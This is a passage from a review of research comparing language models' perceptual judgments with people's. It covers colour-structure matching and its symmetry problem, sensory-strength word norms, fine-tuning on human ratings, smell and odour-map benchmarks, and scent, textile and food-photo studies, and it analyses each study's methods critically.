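A low matching rate does not always mean that two structures differ. If 24 hues were spaced evenly around a circle and a model's dissimilarities were identical to people's, the correlation with the correct labels would be 1. But turning the circle by any number of steps, with or without flipping it over, leaves every distance unchanged, so 48 pairings fit perfectly and the algorithm cannot identify the correct one. A pairing chosen at random from the 48 gets one hue right on average, which is chance level.

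RGB distances have symmetries of this kind. Swapping the red and blue values in every code turns red into blue and orange into azure, but leaves the distance between any two colours the same. *inverting qualia with group theory* describes the six ways of rearranging the three channels. Reversing a channel, so that full strength becomes none and vice versa, also preserves distances. Combining these reversals with the rearrangements gives 48 symmetries for a complete grid of codes.

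The 93 colours in the study do not form a complete grid, so the symmetries are only approximate. Even so, a wrong pairing could fit almost as well as the right one, and small differences between RGB and human judgments could then make the wrong pairing fit better. CIELAB has no exact symmetry of this kind, but its colours also surround a grey axis, and rotating or flipping them around that axis may worsen the fit only slightly.

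Near-symmetry is therefore a plausible explanation for the low scores of both colour spaces, but the matching rates alone can't confirm it. If the search had turned or flipped the colour wheel, neighbouring colours would still be matched to neighbouring colours, but in the wrong part of the wheel. If the structures differed more deeply, the wrong matches would be scattered. The researchers could also compare the sum for the correct pairing with the sum for the pairing the search chose. A near-tie would point to symmetry, and a lower sum for the correct pairing would mean that the search had failed. Either result would make GPT-4's advantage over CIELAB smaller than their matching rates of 91.4% and 4.3% suggest.

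Symmetry is also behind an old philosophical puzzle, in which one person sees tomatoes the way another sees grass and neither can tell, because they agree on every comparison between colours. Critics of the matching studies have focused more on this question of experience than on the algorithm. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen objects to treating people with the same colour structure as having the same experiences. He notes that language models can also produce matching structures, but that this doesn't mean they experience colour. In their *Response to Open Review of Kawakita et al., 2023*, the researchers agree that matching structures are not sufficient for shared experience, though they describe them as necessary.

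### Later uses of the method

There seems to be no published repeat of the 93-colour test with a language model from 2025 or 2026. The closest later work uses other kinds of model or judgment.

*Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes how Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared 16 networks with human judgments of colour similarity, using both RSA and matching without labels. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, came closest to the fine detail of people's judgments.

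CLIP also did best with objects. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, compared 27 vision networks with human judgments of 1,854 objects. Most of the trained networks correlated with the human judgments at around 0.4 to 0.5. But some versions of CLIP matched about 20% of the objects, while networks trained on images without labels or captions did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that language helps networks learn fine distinctions. CLIP's larger training sets could instead explain this, but a network trained on about a billion unlabelled images also did no better than chance in its lowest-sum run.

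Takahashi and colleagues also found that the matching rate can depend heavily on which run of the search a researcher reports. They call the rate "a highly discontinuous metric" because a slightly different solution can match far more or far fewer items. Several networks trained with labels or captions were at chance in the run with the lowest sum, but most reached about 10% in their best-matching run. Finding the best-matching run requires the labels, so the researchers raised the chance level to account for picking the best of 500 runs. Reporting both runs for CIELAB would help show whether its 4.3% reflects a real mismatch or an unlucky solution.

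In a test on emotions, a language model matched people on broad groups but on few individual items. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 550 short videos. For each video, the model estimated how strongly people would feel each of 80 emotions. The study compared these estimates with people's ratings, and compared two groups of raters with each other.

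| | Correlation of structures | Same video matched | Same category matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with people | 0.56 | 2.4% | 50.5% |
| One group of people with another | 0.86 | 16.4% | 66.2% |
| Shuffled ratings | about 0 | 1.0–1.2% | 17–19% |

The categories were ten clusters of videos that made people feel similar things. Asanuma and colleagues counted a video as matched if its correct entry in the table was above zero. This rule is looser than the colour study's, so the two studies' matching rates are not comparable. Gemini's ratings of individual videos agreed with people's slightly better than the two human groups' ratings agreed with each other (0.37 against 0.31). But Gemini misjudged some videos whose meaning depended on context, and it did much worse than the human groups at matching the relations between videos.

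Even people's descriptions can lose the detail needed for matching. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* used the same method to compare how people judged materials by eye with how they described them in words. The two structures agreed on broad categories, but the individual materials did not match one to one. A model that learned about materials only from such descriptions could lack the same detail.

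## Ratings of how strongly words evoke each sense

Sensory norms record only how much each sense matters to a concept, so they test coarser knowledge than colour matching does. But they cover tens of thousands of words, and they measure taste, touch and smell in the same way as sight.

### The Lancaster and Glasgow Norms

Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019), in *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, collected ratings from 3,500 people for 39,707 English words and two-word phrases. In one survey, participants rated from 0 to 5 how much they experience a concept through sight, hearing, taste, smell, touch, and interoception, which means sensations inside the body, such as hunger. In a separate survey, participants rated how much each concept involves actions with five parts of the body, such as the hand or the mouth.

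Each list in the survey about the senses began with five words that showed raters the range of the scale. They included "account", which evokes every sense weakly, "echo", which evokes one strongly, and "liquid", which evokes several strongly. Lynott and Connell had earlier found that people who rate sensory experience in general, instead of one sense at a time, tend to neglect hearing, taste and touch.

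Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, give "teatime" as an example. People's average ratings for it were 2.71 for sight, 2.67 for taste, 2.00 for hearing, 1.81 for smell, and 1.29 each for touch and interoception.

*The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) mostly measure aspects of meaning other than the senses, which makes them a useful comparison. In the study, 829 people from the University of Glasgow community rated 5,553 words on nine scales, with about 33 ratings per word. The arousal scale runs from 1 (calm or sleepy) to 9 (excited or wide awake). The size scale also covers abstract things, so "castle" and "wealth" both count as big, while "pocket" and "unique" count as small. Two of the scales are still close to the senses, since ratings of how concrete a word is and how easily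 it brings an image to mind correlate with the Lancaster ratings for sight at 0.62 and 0.69, respectively.

### Four models on 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The models rated about 4,442 words that appear in both sets of norms, using seven Glasgow scales and the scales for the six senses and five body parts. Questions worded "do you experience" produced replies that the models had no body, so the researchers changed the wording to "do human beings experience".

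The models' average ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.5 on most of the Glasgow scales. GPT-4's correlation was 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness. Correlations were generally lower for the senses and lower still for actions, although GPT-4's was 0.76 for touch.

The researchers then compared the models with individual people. For each scale, they correlated one person's ratings with another's, and each model's ratings with each person's. The table shows the number of scales on which a model's correlations with people were not significantly lower than people's correlations with each other.

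| Model | Non-sensory scales (7) | Senses (6) | Actions (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **All four** | **16 of 28** | **4 of 24** | **2 of 20** |

The totals support the paper's title, but it describes the three weaker models much better than GPT-4, which had all the successes on the senses and actions. GPT-4 agreed with individuals slightly better than they agreed with each other on touch and sight, about equally well on taste and interoception, a little less well on smell, and much less well on hearing. For taste, the average gap between model–person and person–person correlations was 0.05 standard deviations for GPT-4, 2.8 for GPT-3.5 and more than 5 for both Google models.

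GPT-4's training on images is unlikely to explain its ratings of taste. Xu and colleagues later found that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this result as support for their conclusion, because DeepSeek-V3 also did worse on the senses and actions than on the other scales. The result suggests just as strongly that a text-only model can perform much better than GPT-3.5.

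As with pitch and consonants, one person is an easier standard to match than a panel. The researchers had 22,730 pairs of people for each Glasgow scale but only 105 for each sense, because few people had rated enough of the same words. Having fewer pairs makes a real shortfall harder to detect, which should have made the models look better on the senses, but the three weaker models still failed on every sense.

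Comparing ratings one scale at a time can miss how the senses combine. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is more like noodles than like roses because of how it looks and tastes. Xu and colleagues therefore also used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare each model with each person on all six sensory ratings together. They did the same for the non-sensory and action scales.

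The average correlation for OpenAI's two models was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensory scales, but 0.21 lower for actions. For Google's two models, it was about 0.24 lower for the senses and 0.22 lower for actions. GPT-4 seems to have scored about 0.45 on both the senses and the non-sensory scales. On this measure, nearly all the sensory gap comes from the Google models, while the gap for actions appears in both families.

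### Concreteness and other norms

Abstract words such as "justice" might have caused the gap, since people and models may have little basis for rating how strongly such words evoke a taste. Xu and colleagues controlled for concreteness statistically, and the pattern of correlations barely changed. They also sorted the words by concreteness into groups of 100 and found no overall trend, though agreement on the senses may have been somewhat better for concrete words.

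The models also rated words on similar scales from other published norms as a further check. GPT-3.5's pleasantness ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with people's, compared with 0.90 on the Glasgow Norms. GPT-4's correlation was 0.88 for how easily people can grasp an object, which relates to both touch and hand actions. The Google models were less consistent. Gemini's correlation for arousal fell from 0.66 to 0.15, and PaLM's for pleasantness fell from 0.78 to 0.44.

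The researchers conclude that their findings mostly reflect what the models can do, not the particular prompts. However, they ran this check only on scales where a model had already scored above 0.6. The check therefore supports the successes, but a different prompt might still have removed some of the failures. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* provides better evidence that the gap is general, because another group of models also matched people significantly better on the Glasgow Norms than on the Lancaster ratings of the senses.

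### How far the models are from people

Lee and colleagues looked more closely at the senses, using 3,611 familiar words from the Lancaster Norms and four OpenAI models. Each model rated each word ten times, with the instructions that people had received. To compare all six senses at once, the researchers used cosine distance:

distance = 1 − Σhm / √(Σh² × Σm²)

Here h and m are the human and model ratings of a word for each sense. The distance is 0 when the two sets of ratings have the same proportions. GPT-4o rated "teatime" 4.4 for taste and 3.8 for smell, and rated it higher than people did for every sense except hearing. The distance between its ratings and the human ratings was still only 0.032, because raising all the ratings in proportion doesn't change the distance. For comparison, rating "teatime" at the human average for each sense across all the words would give a distance of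 about 0.16.

GPT-4's ratings were closest to people's, with an average distance of 0.053, followed by GPT-4o at 0.062, GPT-4o-mini at 0.094 and GPT-3.5 at 0.172. When the researchers split the human raters into two groups of ten, the groups' ratings were 0.037 apart on average, so GPT-4's distance from people was about 40% larger than the distance between the two groups.

That comparison makes the models look better than it should, because the researchers measured the models' distance from the average of all the raters, usually about 20 per word, which is less noisy than an average of ten. If the noise shrinks with the number of raters in the usual way, two panels of 20 would be only about 0.019 apart, and GPT-4 was nearly three times that far from the raters' average.

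The correlations for individual senses give a more favourable impression.

| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Ten people with ten others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Interoception | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Sight | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

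Taste and smell have the lowest correlations even between people, which may reflect how agreement was measured more than disagreement about which things have a taste. *Sensorimotor distance* reports reliabilities of 0.85 to 0.96 across the Lancaster scales, using a measure based on the ratings themselves. Lee and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the ratings. The average taste rating was 0.38 out of 5, so most of the words evoke almost no taste, and their order is largely noise. A model could separate foods from everything else perfectly and still have a low correlation.

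### Words on which people and models disagree

Where GPT-4 and GPT-4o differed most from people, they usually gave higher ratings. Lee and colleagues found 204 large disagreements on individual senses, and the models' rating was higher in 154 of them, including 42 of the 44 for smell.

People rated "vineyard" as mainly visual, with a little smell. Both models also gave it a high rating for smell and moderate ratings for taste and touch, and a follow-up answer mentioned grapes and wine. The models similarly gave "clothier" a high rating for touch, apparently because clothiers handle fabric, and linked "nostril" strongly with smell. They also overrated "toughly" for touch, as if it meant "tough".

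The opposite happened with some illnesses. People rated "leukemia" high for interoception, but the models rated it low. Lee and colleagues suggest that people think of pain or fear, while the models' ratings stay closer to the word's definition. The contrast was similar for "wheat", which people rated high for taste, probably because they thought of bread and other foods made from it.

The norms measure how people say they experience a concept, so the models' broader ratings match them poorly even when the sensations they add are real. The researchers argue that these ratings may sometimes capture a word's sensory qualities better than people's do. Vineyards have a smell, for example, but a rater who has never visited one might forget it. Still, anyone who used GPT-4's ratings in place of human ones would overstate how much smell and taste matter to many words.

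*Words that make SENSE* (2026) used a language model's representations of words and parts of words to predict sensory ratings for invented words. The correlation between these predictions and how often people selected the words for each sense was 0.69 for hearing, 0.56 for sight and 0.54 for taste. For smell and touch, the correlations were below 0.2 and not significant. Invented words don't name anything people have experienced, so both the predictions and people's choices must have relied on clues such as spelling or resemblance to real words.

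### Training a model on human ratings

A low score can mean that a model lacks the information, or that it has the information but doesn't turn it into the ratings people would give. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the second explanation in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, continuing its training on a small set of human ratings.

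The researchers trained one version of the model on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 English words on all 11 scales, including those for actions, another on Dutch ratings of the six senses, and a third on 800 multiple-choice questions about sensory knowledge. All three versions rated 1,572 words that were not in the ratings used for training, and the researchers compared the results with human ratings using representational similarity analysis (RSA).

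| Version of GPT-4o-mini | English words, all 11 scales | Dutch words, six senses |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Trained on English ratings | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Trained on Dutch ratings | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The gains carried over to new words and to the other language, and partly from the senses to actions. The version trained on Dutch ratings was trained without any ratings of actions, but its RSA score for actions rose from 0.11 to 0.35.

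Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini gave "shouter" similar ratings on every scale. After fine-tuning on a few thousand English ratings of other words, its ratings for "shouter" peaked clearly for hearing and mouth actions, as people's did. Ratings of other words can't have taught the model that shouting involves hearing and the mouth, so it must have learned this in its original training. Its ratings before fine-tuning therefore seem to have understated what it had learned.

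Its starting scores may also have been unusually low because of the prompt. Wu and colleagues asked about one sense at a time, took one answer at temperature 0, and found a correlation of −0.08 between GPT-4o-mini's ratings for sight and people's. Lee and colleagues asked the same version of the model about all six senses together, averaged ten answers, and found a correlation of 0.33 for sight. The two studies used different words, which may explain part of the difference, but some of the error that fine-tuning corrected could have come from the prompt.

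Training on the multiple-choice questions helped much less. It raised the RSA score for actions only from 0.11 to 0.14 and left the average accuracy of the ratings for individual English words essentially unchanged. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains depend heavily on the form of the task. This is plausible, but the amount of training could also explain the difference, since the version trained on English ratings had almost 26,000 examples and the multiple-choice version had 800.

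Ratings for taste and smell improved least. The correlation for taste rose from 0.36 to only 0.56, while the version trained on English ratings passed 0.8 on seven of the 11 scales. The researchers point out that most human ratings for taste and smell are below 1, which gives a model little to learn from. Having so many low ratings also limits a rank correlation, for the reason given earlier.

Wu and colleagues go further and argue that fine-tuning reorganised the model's representations. Their main evidence is that the words the model rated most accurately before fine-tuning were not the ones it rated most accurately afterwards. But they measured only the model's answers, and a model that had merely learned to use the rating scale as people do could show the same change.

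### Rating a sense and mentioning it unprompted

Every rating task specifies which sense the model should consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compares these tasks with one in which the model has to choose what to mention. The 21 models tested include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the first experiment, the models listed four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. The example in the prompt was "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" for "sympathy". Another model sorted the properties into four categories: things people can sense or do, inner states and emotions, social situations, and verbal associations. The researchers then correlated how often each category came up for each word in the models' lists with how often it came up in people's lists.

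The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had an average correlation of 0.375 with people's responses, compared with about 0.97 between two panels of people. The models gave more verbal associations than people and fewer inner states and emotions. They mentioned sensory and bodily properties about as often as people overall, but for different words, and no model's correlation for that category exceeded about 0.35. Larger and newer models did no better. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.26.

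These human data came from a German study, while the models worked with English translations. A second experiment used English data and 236 abstract words. The task was to give five clues that would help someone guess the word, and the instructions mentioned how things look, feel or sound. The best correlation was still only 0.36, against 0.91 between people. Errors in sorting the properties don't explain the gap either, because human coders produced almost the same scores when they sorted three of the models' answers by hand.

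The same 21 models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues had them rate 751 nouns on 14 given dimensions, such as colour, touch, emotion and time. The models rated their agreement with statements like "I relate this word with human emotion" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The best model's ratings, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings.

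The paper reports a human ceiling of 0.89 in its main text and about 0.78 in an appendix. The lower figure is the expected correlation between two panels. This implies a ceiling of about 0.88 for a noise-free model, so the two figures may be more consistent than they look. Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore predicted the average ratings almost as well as a second panel would, and accounted for about three-quarters of the variance that any model could explain.

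On the five sensory dimensions alone, several recent models did better still. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.87, while the small model Gemma 3 4B scored −0.09. When they rate the senses directly, the best models therefore no longer seem to have the weakness that Xu and colleagues found in most of the 2023 models. The two studies used different words, scales and types of correlation, so they don't show exactly how much the models improved. Movement remains difficult, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring only 0.12 and Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 0.39.

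The contrast between rating and listing may come partly from the choice of words. The rating task mixed concrete and abstract nouns, and it is fairly easy to predict that people will associate colour more with a banana than with justice. The main listing results covered only abstract words. When Chlapanis and colleagues had models list properties of 119 concrete words, the correlations rose to between 0.29 and 0.53. The researchers conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, but these scores are still far below the human figure of more than 0.9.

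A model's lists may also vary less than people's, as with the word associations described earlier. That would lower the correlation even if the model listed only properties that people often gave.

A rating shows whether a model can judge how important a sense is when asked about it, which is enough for a researcher who wants to extend the norms to new words. It doesn't show whether the model would mention that sense without being asked. An assistant might correctly rate smell as important to a wine and still leave it out when a customer asks what the wine is like.

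## Smell, food and touch

A model can tell roughly where a colour or a tone lies among the others from its hex code or frequency, but smells have no such code. Chemists can write any molecule's atoms and bonds as a line of text in a notation called SMILES, but molecules with very similar lines can smell different. The two mirror-image forms of carvone, for example, have almost identical SMILES codes, yet one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. According to *Predicting natural language descriptions of mono-molecular odorants* (2018), decades of research have also failed to produce a standard set of primary odour words. Touch is no easier to put into words. In *TouchAI* (2024), Zhong, Gatti and colleagues point out that "soft" can describe a smooth surface, a flexible structure or a gentle temperature.

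People also struggle to put smells into words, at least in English. Majid (2021), in *Human Olfaction at the Intersection of Language, Culture, and Biology*, reports that people associate 74% of almost 40,000 English words mainly with sight and less than 1% mainly with smell. A collection of writing about the Lake District contained 28,445 descriptions of sights and 78 of smells. English speakers often give the wrong name when they sniff coffee or banana from an unmarked jar. But people are good at telling smells apart, so a test that relies on words can miss much of what they perceive.

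### Questions about molecules

*Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 model configurations on 1,010 questions about smell. Some configurations were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 64.4%, on its highest reasoning setting.

| Question | Number | Source of the correct answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | Guessing |
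|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this molecule smell? | 175 | Chemical dataset | 92.0% | 50% |
| Which of four words describes it best? | 175 | Fragrance-industry glossary | 77.7% | 25% |
| Which of two molecules smells stronger? | 175 | Human ratings | 74.9% | 50% |
| Which of two smells more pleasant? | 175 | Human ratings | 74.3% | 50% |
| Which of 138 words apply? | 100 | Fragrance catalogues | 38.9% (F1) | |
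| How similar are two mixtures? | 100 | Human ratings | 26.0% | 25% |
| Which smell receptors does it activate? | 80 | Laboratory measurements | 51.1% (F1) | |
| Which food or other source gives off these compounds? | 30 | Compound database | 80.0% | 25% |

The overall score is a plain average of the eight categories, so the 30 questions about sources count as much as the 175 about pleasantness. It also mixes factual knowledge and agreement with human judgments. A model can recall enough chemistry to identify which receptors a molecule activates, or which food gives off certain compounds. Only the questions about strength, pleasantness and mixtures are scored against ratings from panels of people. The descriptor questions fall in between, because their answers are labels from the fragrance industry.

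For the questions on strength and pleasantness, the researchers chose pairs of molecules whose average human ratings were at least 10 points apart on a 100-point scale. All 21 configurations scored between 70.3% and 74.9% on pleasantness, including Llama 3.3 70B, which came last overall. With 175 questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Perhaps every model has learned the same rough rules about which kinds of molecule smell good, or the human ratings don't clearly show which molecule is more pleasant in the pairs the models get wrong.

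Another weakness of the strength questions is that they don't mention concentration. People rated hexan-2-one at 72 for strength and pyrazine at 21, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and o3 all chose pyrazine. The concentrations people smelled might explain this, but the models may also have confused pyrazine with related compounds, several of which are known for their strong smell.

The models did worst on mixtures, where the best score, from DeepSeek Reasoner, was 35%. They seem to have judged similarity by how many molecules two mixtures shared. Accuracy was about 85% when similar-smelling mixtures had many molecules in common, but almost zero when they had few. Mixtures can smell alike without sharing any molecules, so this shortcut fails in the cases that most require knowledge of smell.

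Scores for choosing among 138 words to describe a smell are harder to interpret, because the catalogues that define the correct words may be incomplete. F1 combines the share of the model's choices that were correct with the share of correct words that it found. The catalogues describe 2,3-dimethylpentanal as "ethereal" and "green". GPT-5 Pro chose eight words, including "green", "fresh" and "fruity". Only "green" matched, so one of the model's eight choices was correct and it found one of the two correct words, which gives an F1 of 0.20. Some of the other seven words might also suit the smell.

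### Names, codes and languages

Every configuration did better when the questions gave molecules' names instead of their SMILES codes. The gain averaged about 7 percentage points and ranged from 2.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 18.9 for Llama 3.3 70B. Makri and colleagues conclude that models know about smells mainly through associations with words, and do little reasoning from molecular structure. But a model could work out the name from the code and then recall what people have written about that compound, so a small gap doesn't prove that it reasons from structure. Extra reasoning added no more than about 2 points for any model.

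The researchers also tested the 138-word task in 21 languages, using translations by GPT-5.2. English gave the best results on average. To combine the languages, they calculated the share of languages in which a model chose each word. They scored these shares by AUROC, the probability that a word that applies to a molecule has a higher share than one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. DeepSeek scored 0.828 with all 21 languages, compared with 0.778 for the best language family, Germanic (English, German and Swedish). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of any single model, at 0.864.

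The researchers suggest that the languages contribute complementary knowledge about smell. But the comparison is between 21 votes and three, and extra votes would probably help even if every language carried the same information, because they average out random errors and rank the words more finely. Asking each question 21 times in English would show how much of the gain comes from the languages themselves.

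### Odour maps

Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026), in *Odor Maps from the LLM-Derived Similarity Scores*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for similarity ratings directly, as Marjieh and colleagues had done for other senses. They gave the model the names of two odorants at a time, such as "cis-3-hexenol" and "beta-ionone", and asked for a score from 0 to 1. Their human data came from an atlas that Andrew Dravnieks published in 1985, for which more than 100 people rated, from 0 to 5, how well each of 146 words described each smell. The researchers calculated the distances between 160 odorants from these ratings.

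Across 12,720 pairs, the model's scores correlated with the human data at 0.33, so they accounted for about 11% of the variance. With so many raters, noise in the averages is unlikely to be the main reason for the low correlation. The choice of human measure may matter more, because the people in the atlas described smells one at a time rather than rating how similar two smells were. A model could judge similarity as people do and still disagree with distances calculated from those descriptions.

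The only baselines were three smaller models from Google's Gemma 3 family, whose scores rose with their size. A baseline that used only the compounds' names would be more informative. Alcohols lie close together on both the human map and the model's, as do carboxylic acids, but a program with no information about smell could often group these compounds by the ending "-ol" or the word "acid" in their names.

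Harada and colleagues then mapped 75 essential oils using GPT-4o-mini's scores, and found that examples of floral, citrus and woody oils formed separate groups. They had no human ratings of these oils to compare with the map. A model could also place lemon near grapefruit because both are citrus fruits, without any information about how they smell.

### Guessing a scent or a textile from a description

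In two studies from University College London, people described something they were smelling or touching, without naming it, and a program tried to identify it. The program used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each description, and stored texts about 20 candidates, into lists of numbers. It then guessed the candidate whose list was most similar to the description's.

*Sniff AI* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used scents such as lemon, rose and cedarwood. In the touch study, Zhong and colleagues hid textiles in a box so people could feel but not see them. Each study had 40 participants. In the comparison tasks, people described how the target differed from another scent or textile already identified to the program.

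| Task | Rounds | Guesses allowed | Identified | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe one scent | 80 | 3 | 27.5% | about 15% |
| Compare two scents | 160 | 5 | 37.5% | about 25% |
| Compare two textiles | 80 | 5 | 22.5% | 23.7% |

The program therefore did somewhat better than chance with scents and no better than chance with textiles. Its results varied widely between scents. It identified lemon in all four rounds of the first task but never identified rosemary in either task. In the second task, it was most successful with peppermint, which it identified in seven of eight rounds. However, it guessed peppermint 137 times in 648 attempts, about four times as often as if it had chosen evenly among the scents.

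Results for single textiles are even less reliable, because each was the target only four times. The program identified silk satin every time, but it also guessed silk satin unusually often. It never identified ten of the 20 textiles, including denim, but random guessing would miss about seven.

The design may have made both tasks harder than necessary. The stored text for rosemary, for example, gave its botanical source and a chemical registry number but didn't describe its smell. One person described a fresh, green plant you might use in a stew or with chicken, and the program guessed eucalyptus. A chat model could use the cooking clue to rule out eucalyptus, so these results are weak evidence of how well today's assistants would do.

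The comparison tasks also relied on a questionable step, in which the program added the numbers for the person's description to those for the known item and looked for the candidate closest to the result. This works only if "less minty" moves the result away from mint, but the word "minty" might pull it towards mint instead. One participant did complain that the system was obsessed with "minty and non-minty" smells.

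Zhong and colleagues also compared the stored texts for the textiles with one another, and the similarities between the texts correlated at 0.44 with people's ratings of how similar the textiles felt. The embedding model evidently captured something about the textiles, although the texts listed materials and uses as well as physical qualities. People rated only 137 of the 190 possible pairs, averaging about 2.5 ratings per rated pair, so noise probably lowered the correlation.

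The researchers suspect that text contains too little about textiles. Colour words made up 0.15% of a collection of Wikipedia articles, while words from the names of the study's textiles made up 0.0033%. The count shows that people write about colours more often than about particular fabrics, but it left out words such as "soft" and "rough", so it doesn't measure how often they describe touch.

### Describing materials in Japanese

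A model can describe a material well without using the words that people chose. Shiono, Brassard and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Alignment with Human Perception*, studied *shitsukan*, a Japanese term for the whole sensory experience of an object, including its physical properties, its state and the impression it makes. They showed people pictures of objects and collected the *shitsukan* words that came to mind.

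They then tested whether models could recognise these qualities in pictures, identify which words typically suit an object, and tell valid *shitsukan* words from invalid ones. Accuracy was mixed. The models' words overlapped little with people's, but people judged the models' words natural. Counting shared words therefore made the models look worse than they were, much as a short catalogue entry can make a reasonable description of a smell look wrong. However, natural wording is a lower standard than accuracy, because a natural phrase can still misdescribe the object.

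### Food photographs

For *FoodSense*, Ishraq, Aarushi and colleagues (2026) asked 8,382 people to rate the likely taste, smell, texture and sound of food from photographs. Each of the 2,987 photographs received about 22 sets of ratings. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Gemma 3 27B on some of the photographs and tested it on 438 others. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.37 with people's average ratings. The best model tested without this training, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored 0.25.

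The low score is easier to judge beside the agreement between raters.

| | One person with another | One person with a panel's average (estimate) | Fine-tuned model with a panel's average | Reliability of the panel's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Smell | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Texture | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Sound | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.70 |

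One person's estimated correlation with the panel's average is the square root of the agreement between two people times the reliability of the average. For taste, this is √(0.169 × 0.813), or 0.37. The fine-tuned model predicted the panel's average about as well as one person would. A second panel would have done far better, with a correlation of about 0.81 for taste, and a noise-free predictor would have reached 0.90. The model accounted for only about a fifth of the explainable variance in taste, smell and texture, and about an eighth for sound. The model's scores above may also be too high, because the paper's comparison of training methods reports an average correlation of only 0.30 for what appears to be the same model.

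People rated the food on a scale from "very bad" to "very good", so their scores show how much they expected to like its taste or sound, not how sweet or loud they expected it to be. The models were prompted to score the likely sensory experience out of 5, with no explanation of the scale. People gave one plate of steak and rice 4.1 for sound, while the fine-tuned model gave it 2.5 and described it as relatively quiet. The model seems to have rated loudness rather than how good the dish would sound.

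Some of the benefit of fine-tuning may therefore have come from learning what the scale meant. Ishraq and colleagues themselves sometimes describe the ratings as measures of intensity. A fair test would give the other models the same question and scale that people were given.

### Models, words or raters

Noise in the human data cannot explain most of the language models' errors with odour mixtures. Makri and colleagues report that the best language models' similarity ratings for mixtures correlated with people's at only about 0.35, while a specialised model trained on smell data reached 0.78 in earlier work. The two figures may not come from the same mixtures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people's judgments follow a pattern that language models miss. Taleb, Vasco and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Transformers Smell Like Humans?* that models trained on chemical structures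 represent odours much as people perceive them. Molecular structure therefore contains information about smell that general language models seem to use poorly.

The cause of the failures with spoken descriptions is harder to identify. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* (Mascart, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compared independent descriptions of the same molecules from three odour collections. Ordinary embedding models hardly distinguished two descriptions of one molecule from descriptions of two different molecules. After the researchers trained the models on smell descriptions, the correct match was among the 20 closest candidates 64% of the time, up from 38%. The descriptions therefore contained information that the ordinary models did not capture, and the same weakness could have affected the guessing program in *Sniff AI*.

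People describe the same smell in different words, which limits how closely a model's descriptions can match theirs. Mascart and colleagues used a measure of shared words on which identical descriptions score 100. Two human descriptions of the same molecule scored 59 on average, and descriptions generated from the molecule's structure scored 46 against human ones. A language model had turned both the human and the generated descriptions into full sentences, which may have made them more alike. Even so, 59 is a more realistic target than 100 for generated descriptions.

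A lack of words doesn't seem to explain which scents and textiles the guessing program missed. People write about roses far more than about oakmoss, but in the first scent task the program identified oakmoss in three of four rounds and rose in none. Participants described faux fur in fairly similar terms, yet the program never identified it. With only four rounds for each item, neither result is conclusive. A better test would have other people guess from the same descriptions. If they recognised rosemary from the clue about stews and chicken, that would show that the clue was adequate and the program failed to interpret it.

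## Differences between languages and between people

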